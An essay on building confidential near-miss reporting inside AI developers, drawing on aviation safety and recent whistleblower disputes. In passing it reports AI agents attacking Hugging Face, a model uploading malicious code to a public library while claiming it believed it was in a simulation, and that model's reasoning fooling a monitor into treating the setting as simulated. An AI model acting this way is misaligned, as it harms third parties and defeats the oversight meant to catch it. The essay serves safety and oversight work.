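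Anthropic gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024. It now commits in the RSP not to impose such clauses on employees, candidates or former employees in a way that would discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause it does offer will not stop anyone from revealing that the clause exists. Secret clauses are especially harmful because current staff cannot tell whether former colleagues are silent because they have no criticism or because they are not allowed to voice it.

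Meta, by contrast, has enforced an agreement that Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of global public policy, signed when she left. Meta argued that she had broken it, and an emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. The index's reviewers thought Meta's written policy was reasonable but that enforcing this agreement undermined it. The memoir was not a near-miss report, and Meta may be legally entitled to enforce the contract. But an engineer deciding whether to report a problem will probably know more about that case than about the Whistleblower and Complaint Policy.

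### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

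The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that he was told he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, and Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the researchers' open letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

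According to details reported later that month, OpenAI checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). The researchers maintain that they never shared confidential information outside the company.

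Both accounts could be partly true. Researchers whose job includes talking to outsiders may break a rule about how to do it, and a company may enforce the rule more strictly against people whose conclusions it dislikes. Disappearing messages could be an ordinary precaution or a way of hiding a leak. Outsiders can't settle the matter from what either side has published.

Whichever account is right, the written protections would have been little help to the researchers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy broadly protects disclosures to outsiders, but its note mentions only government agencies that enforce laws, and neither METR nor Redwood Research is one. In July, the institute had given OpenAI no marks for protecting staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind got full marks. SB 53's ban on retaliation does not cover reports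 to such organizations either.

The researchers wrote that they feared "internal and external communications" about their dismissals had made staff less willing to speak freely and disagree openly about safety. Nobody has published evidence on whether OpenAI's staff now raise fewer concerns, but the fear is reasonable given what happened to reporting when the FAA broke its promise of immunity.

OpenAI's case is different because the researchers were not fired for a report made through an internal channel. In principle, an OpenAI engineer could still report her own training mistake to the company as safely as before. But staff need to know which conduct the company will punish, and they can't learn that from a phrase as vague as "handling sensitive information." OpenAI may have legal reasons for not being more specific. Reports that it examined colleagues' phones could also make staff doubt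 that an anonymous line is anonymous.

On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They asked for a reply by 13 November.

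The lawmakers' letter also repeats a New York Times report that, months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin reports that OpenAI's 31 August reply to a previous letter from Casar did not mention these warnings.

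If this account is accurate, the two employees noticed a hazard before it caused harm and described it to managers who had the authority to deal with it, which is everything a reporting system requires of staff. OpenAI has since built new monitors, and when it replayed the Hugging Face attack, the monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead.

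## What the five conditions would require inside an AI developer

Reason drew his five conditions from aviation, where a pilot holds a licence, usually belongs to a union and answers to a regulator as well as an airline. An engineer at an AI developer usually has an employer but no licence, union or regulator. The evidence on the conditions comes from older industries, so applying them to AI is partly guesswork, though researchers have proposed some of what developers would need.

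### Indemnity without a licence

An AI engineer's employer controls most of what she could lose by reporting: her job, her unvested shares, and her access to models and computers. This makes indemnity simpler than in aviation, because the employer can rule out most of the likely punishments by itself.

The company would have to name the punishments it rules out. A promise not to dismiss anyone does little to protect a researcher whom managers can quietly leave off the next project. A version of British Airways' Order 608 could bar managers from dismissing people, lowering their performance ratings, withholding their shares or moving them to lesser work because of what they report, unless they took a risk that no reasonably prudent colleague would have taken.

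Access is harder to protect, because a company sometimes has to withdraw it for safety. If an engineer reports that she left an agent running unmonitored all weekend, the company may want to stop her from running agents until somebody has fixed the setup. She will probably feel punished. The company could instead restrict everyone who uses that setup, which is fairer and safer, since her colleagues could make the same mistake.

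Aviation's safety action programs are also hard to copy because airlines run them with labor unions, which Wei and Heim describe as virtually non-existent in the AI industry. Without a union, nobody signs the agreement for the staff or argues for them when managers want an exception. A developer could partly make up for this by writing the promise not to punish reporters into employment contracts, so that a dismissed reporter could sue.

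Order 608 was also meant for a pilot's own errors, but at an AI developer the error may be a manager's decision to hurry. An engineer who reports that her team skipped a third of its tests needs protection from the manager who told her to. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a government-led AI project, recommends a process like the one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where employees can formally dispute a safety decision. Internal auditors could hear the dispute, and the employee could appeal. A company could use such a process when a near-miss report reveals a disagreement, for example over whether a shortened test was good enough.

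Managers should get the same protection if they report their own decisions to hurry. A team leader who cut a test knows what the pressure was and where it came from, while the engineer may only be able to guess.

### Confidentiality where computers log the work

Training and evaluation systems normally record who started each job. If the company circulates a report about a wrong setting in a run last Tuesday, anyone with access to the records can use that one clue to look up the engineer's name. The head of maintenance at the ten-mechanic airline needed three clues to identify the mechanic.

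An analyst can use the same records to look up the run and confirm what happened, then keep the details in a private file. The version for colleagues needs only the kind of setting and the reason it was easy to get wrong.

The company's own AI models also must not have access to near-miss reports. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code so that it could review the company's August 2026 risk report. A model with such access could read any near-miss reports stored in the same places and might repeat their details to somebody who asked. The collector should keep near-miss reports in a separate system.

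Strict secrecy rules may stop people from reporting. An engineer who may not discuss an unreleased model outside her team could reasonably wonder whether she may describe it to the collector, especially after OpenAI dismissed staff over "sensitive information". The company can remove the doubt by writing an exception into the rules. Anthropic made one for METR's investigation of its security incidents, which lets employees share confidential information with the investigators.

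### What a subpoena could reach

In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi (2026) first reported the story in *Scoop*, writing that the agency wanted documents on recent safety incidents. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) adds that each demand is more than 50 pages long and that the agency plans to send others to outside AI organizations.

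These accounts do not mention near-miss reports, but investigators would obviously want a file of staff descriptions of what nearly went wrong. Members of Congress have also requested information from Anthropic, and in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they called its unwillingness to provide it "deeply concerning".

NASA can destroy original reports, but a company that expects an investigation generally has to preserve relevant documents, so Anthropic and OpenAI could hardly start deleting reports about safety incidents now. A developer that doesn't expect an investigation could delete names on a fixed schedule, such as 30 days after analysts finish with each report, but would have to stop if it received a legal demand for the records.

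The company could also have lawyers collect the reports, so that legal privilege might protect them. But privilege covers what staff tell the lawyers, not the underlying facts, and the company could lose it by circulating the reports. The lawyers would also work for the company, whose interests may differ from the reporter's.

A law like the one that shields reports from veterans' hospitals would be more reliable. Wei and Heim suggest that policymakers settle in advance whether courts can obtain incident reports. They cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports had such protection. The physicians were predicting their own behavior, and AI engineers may think about lawsuits less often than doctors do.

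Without such a law, the company should tell staff that it will hide their names from managers but may have to give them to a court or a government agency. Some people will report less because of this warning, but the company would probably lose far more reports if it promised complete secrecy and then had to hand over names.

### Who should collect the reports

An AI developer has at least four possible collectors:

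| Collector | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company's safety team | Understands the models and can act quickly | May have run the test or approved the release in question |
| A committee of the board | Has authority over executives | Meets seldom and lacks technical knowledge |
| An outside evaluator | Has no say over the reporter's job | Depends on the company for access |
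| A shared industry body | Can compare reports from many companies | Far from the work, and may have little to offer the reporter |

The safety team is the natural choice to receive reports if speed matters most, but an engineer may not want to tell the team that one of its own tests was inadequate. A board committee is better placed to hear complaints about executives. However, few engineers would write to the board about a wrong setting, and the committee could not judge many of the reports.

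METR, the non-profit evaluator, comes closest to NASA's position because it has technical skill and no power over a developer's staff. However, its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must consent to an extension. That suits an investigation, but staff deciding whether to trust a collector need to know that it will still be there next year. If the FTC goes ahead with its demands to outside organizations, an outside collector may not keep reports from the government either.

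Outsiders may be more useful for checking the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors look beyond a company's written policies and assess whether its culture seeks out weaknesses before they cause incidents. An auditor could, for example, pick 20 past reports and ask what the company did about each.

In August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Nvidia and Cisco, proposed an industry body called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), SAFE would confidentially collect incidents and near misses and focus on learning instead of blame. Under the draft rules described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would send a first confidential report within four business days. They would have to report an event even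 if the model believed it was in a simulation, which was the excuse Mythos 5 used.

Cawley (2026) reported in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* that the alliance launched without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In September, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

Unlike ASRS, to which its backers compare it, SAFE is built around organizations, so an engineer would depend on her employer to pass on her report. It also offers companies no legal protection for what they disclose. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once reported to NASA that he had clipped restricted airspace after another radio call drowned out part of his instructions. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he writes that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, whose independence made him trust ASRS. He wants reports to stay confidential and the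 lessons to be public by default.

A government agency could fill that gap, and the Federation of American Scientists has proposed that Congress set up a federal AI incident reporting system. But companies may not take part even if the agency is trustworthy. NASA also runs a reporting system for American railways, and Wei and Heim note that only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

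The best arrangement for near-miss reporting is probably a small office inside the company but separate from the research and product departments, with a head who answers to a board committee. Its analysts could be engineers on loan for six months or a year, like the French controllers who leave the control room to investigate incidents. They would understand the reports and could read secret material without special arrangements. The office would send lessons, with names removed, to an industry body, and outside auditors would check its work. Because the office would still be part of the company, as Safety Services was at British Airways, staff would need evidence that it keeps its promises.

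The company should also keep this office separate from its whistleblowing channel. Wei and Heim find that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability well, because the two goals require opposite designs. A person reporting their own mistake needs reassurance, while a person accusing an executive needs an investigator with the power to establish guilt.

### Feedback before the model is obsolete

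An airliner stays in service for decades, so a lesson that takes a year to reach pilots is still useful. AI models change much faster. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its public announcement. A monthly newsletter could have reached staff once or twice in that time. SAFE's draft allows 90 days for an update on the remedy, about twice those six weeks.

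A developer therefore needs to warn people within a day or two if a report reveals a danger in a model they are using, even if nobody has found the cause. The warning might say only that the model has tried to get around a certain scanner and that teams should not rely on it for now.

Lessons about people and procedures last longer. If engineers keep choosing the wrong setting because two options have similar names, they will keep doing so with the next model, so the collector can spend a month finding out why.

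Companies can make substantial changes within weeks. After its 2026 incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built new monitoring for them.

It is less clear how well companies investigate. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic as stating that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations caught misbehaviour by misaligned models. Staff will not keep reporting for long if investigations are poor, even if they get prompt replies.

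### Reports that start from the engineer's own tools

An engineer's computer already holds most of the facts a near-miss report needs. A report button on the page for each training run or evaluation could fill in the model, the settings and the time. The engineer would write only what the computer doesn't record, such as what she expected to happen and why she was in a hurry.

Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic already uses Slack for internal reporting. Reporting this way takes little effort, but a channel that hundreds of people can read is a bad place to admit a mistake. Messaging a private account that copies the report into the collector's system and deletes the original would be nearly as easy.

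Outside researchers have similar difficulties when they find a fault in another organization's model. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool that aims to help them send the right information to the right people. A developer could build a similar tool for its own staff, since new employees may not know which team is responsible for the system that failed.

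Software can file some reports automatically. OpenAI's monitors covered about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and produced roughly 1,000 moderate-severity escalations in five months, according to Carlucci and colleagues. That is about ten per working day, which a small office could handle. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compares the software that runs an agent, and can monitor everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder.

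But monitors can miss incidents. When Anthropic tested its new offline monitors on its earlier incidents, they missed the most serious one, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic also found a January 2026 incident only in August, after its first search had missed the transcripts. Skipped tests leave no transcript, but a simpler program could find them by comparing the lists of planned and completed tests.

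If software reports an engineer's mistake before she does, she may lose the protection that comes with reporting it. The company could give her a few days to add her own account and treat that account as a report, much as the FAA does for pilots under its waiver.

### An evaluation cut short

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on a Thursday, and a team must first test whether it can carry out cyberattacks. The team plans to give the model five attempts at each of 400 tasks, or 2,000 runs.

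The team loses several days to a computer fault. On Tuesday the team leader tells an engineer to drop the 80 longest tasks and run the other 320 once each. The engineer does this and writes in the summary that the model is below the company's limit. She does not mention that only 16% of the planned runs took place.

Afterwards she starts to worry that the test could easily have missed a dangerous ability. A model that solves a task one time in five has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, but only a 20% chance in a single attempt. The dropped tasks were also the longest, and probably the hardest.

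On Tuesday evening she presses the report button on the evaluation's page. The form already shows the model's name and the number of planned and completed runs. She explains why the team cut the test, adds that the leader may not have realised how much the repeated attempts mattered, and ticks a box saying the report affects a decision due within a week, which alerts the analyst on duty.

Only the analyst and the head of the reporting office see her name. The analyst confirms the numbers from the records and phones her only to ask whether the results of any other tests depend on this one.

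The analyst leaves the engineer's name, the time of her report and her comment about the leader out of the alert. It states that the evaluation completed 320 of 2,000 planned runs and that the summary omits this. The engineer approves the wording. Her team has only six people, so the leader might still guess who reported it. To make this harder, the office checks for missing runs before every release, so an alert doesn't prove that anybody complained.

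**Who can delay the release.** *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies need clearly defined authority for disruptive steps during an incident, such as pausing a model's training. Developers' published documents are weak on this point. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a generic developer from public documents and found a named officer who could widen a model's use inside the company, but nobody named who could narrow it. Companies may have such a person without having said so publicly.

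In the invented company, the safety officer can postpone a release, and a rule forbids any release while an alert about the model is unanswered. If the officer wants to go ahead anyway, she must first send her reasons to the board committee. The reporting office never decides whether the model is safe, so it can stay neutral, as NASA tries to. The officer moves the release to Monday, and the team runs the missing tests over the weekend. The model solves three more tasks but stays below the limit.

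On day 1, Wednesday, the analyst tells the engineer that the numbers were right, that the release is on hold, and that the company will not punish her for the incomplete summary. On day 7 she learns the results of the full test and that the office is looking into why the team had so little time. On day 30 she learns that the software now rejects any summary that omits the number of completed runs, and that release schedules now include three spare days.

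She is not told what managers said to her team leader, because that conversation is private. The office asked four other leaders what they would have done, and three said they would have made the same cut, so it recommended changing the schedule instead of disciplining anyone. The rest of the company reads about the case two months later, in a note that combines it with two other hurried tests.

If the leader had told her to hide the missing runs, the analyst would offer to pass the case to the whistleblowing channel. The leader could not expect indemnity for deliberately misleading the people who approve releases.

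### Would open discussion be enough?

Some people at AI companies may think all this is unnecessary because staff already talk openly, and there is some evidence for their view. Anthropic let its technical staff read the parts of its April 2026 risk report that it withheld from the public. According to a passage quoted by Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI employees may ask for a summary of a model's test results, subject to limits on sensitive information. The engineer's colleagues might therefore have spotted the missing runs without a reporting office.

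Anthropic has also published its own mistakes. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several from the company's August report, including agents that ran without monitoring while they had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic could not have published these mistakes if its staff had hidden them.

But the same list includes training that exposed the model's written reasoning to grading pressure, a mistake that Redwood Research had found Anthropic making more than once. Open discussion evidently did not stop Anthropic from repeating it. A reporting office might not have stopped it either, though one of its main jobs would be to notice when a known mistake happens again. The engineer might also be too embarrassed about her incomplete summary to raise it openly.

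A company could test the objection cheaply by running a reporting office for a year and counting how many of the useful reports concerned something staff had already discussed in a chat channel. If nearly all of them did, it could close the office.

### Would indemnity protect careless people?

Indemnity could be more dangerous at an AI developer than at an airline. A careless pilot risks her own life as well as her passengers', but an engineer who is careless with a dangerous model may mainly endanger strangers who never agreed to her indemnity.

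Under indemnity, the company could still retrain the engineer or have a colleague check her work, as long as it did the same for others who made similar errors. Indemnity would not cover reckless conduct. Without indemnity, an engineer who expects punishment may keep quiet about her carelessness. This argument for indemnity is strongest for mistakes that nobody else would discover. If logs would expose the mistake anyway, indemnity is less useful, though it may still help the company learn why the mistake happened.

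Many people would object more strongly to forgiving a company. A reader of Accascina's essay commented that lawmakers would find it hard to offer AI providers the kind of immunity pilots get. But a company can promise not to punish its staff even if it has no immunity itself. If the invented developer had released the model and somebody had used it in an attack, the engineer's indemnity would not have reduced the developer's liability.

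### Would written reports create evidence against the company?

The legal objection is harder to answer. A lawyer might advise the company not to ask staff for written near-miss reports, since opponents could use them in court. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms that fear litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. An essay from the AI Incident Database warns that product liability may make it harder for companies to collect incident reports, and notes that many companies collect bug reports and user complaints instead. Calling a near miss a bug would not hide it from investigators who ask for all documents about a safety problem.

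Much of the evidence exists whether or not an engineer files a report. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and a court could demand the relevant ones. In the invented case, the logs would show 320 completed runs. Without the report, the company would still have that damaging record, and it would also have a model it had not properly tested.

Reports, unlike logs, prove that the company knew about a problem. Staff who understand this may write less frankly, or prefer to phone. The office could accept calls and write down only the facts it needs to fix the problem, without guesses about who was to blame. That would protect people somewhat, but the office would lose some of the detail that Dekker and Laursen found valuable in reports that operators no longer wrote for their managers.

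A developer's legal position depends most on how it responds to reports. A report with a fix attached can show a court that the developer took care, but unanswered reports would show that it knew about the dangers and ignored them. A developer should therefore not invite more reports than its staff can handle.
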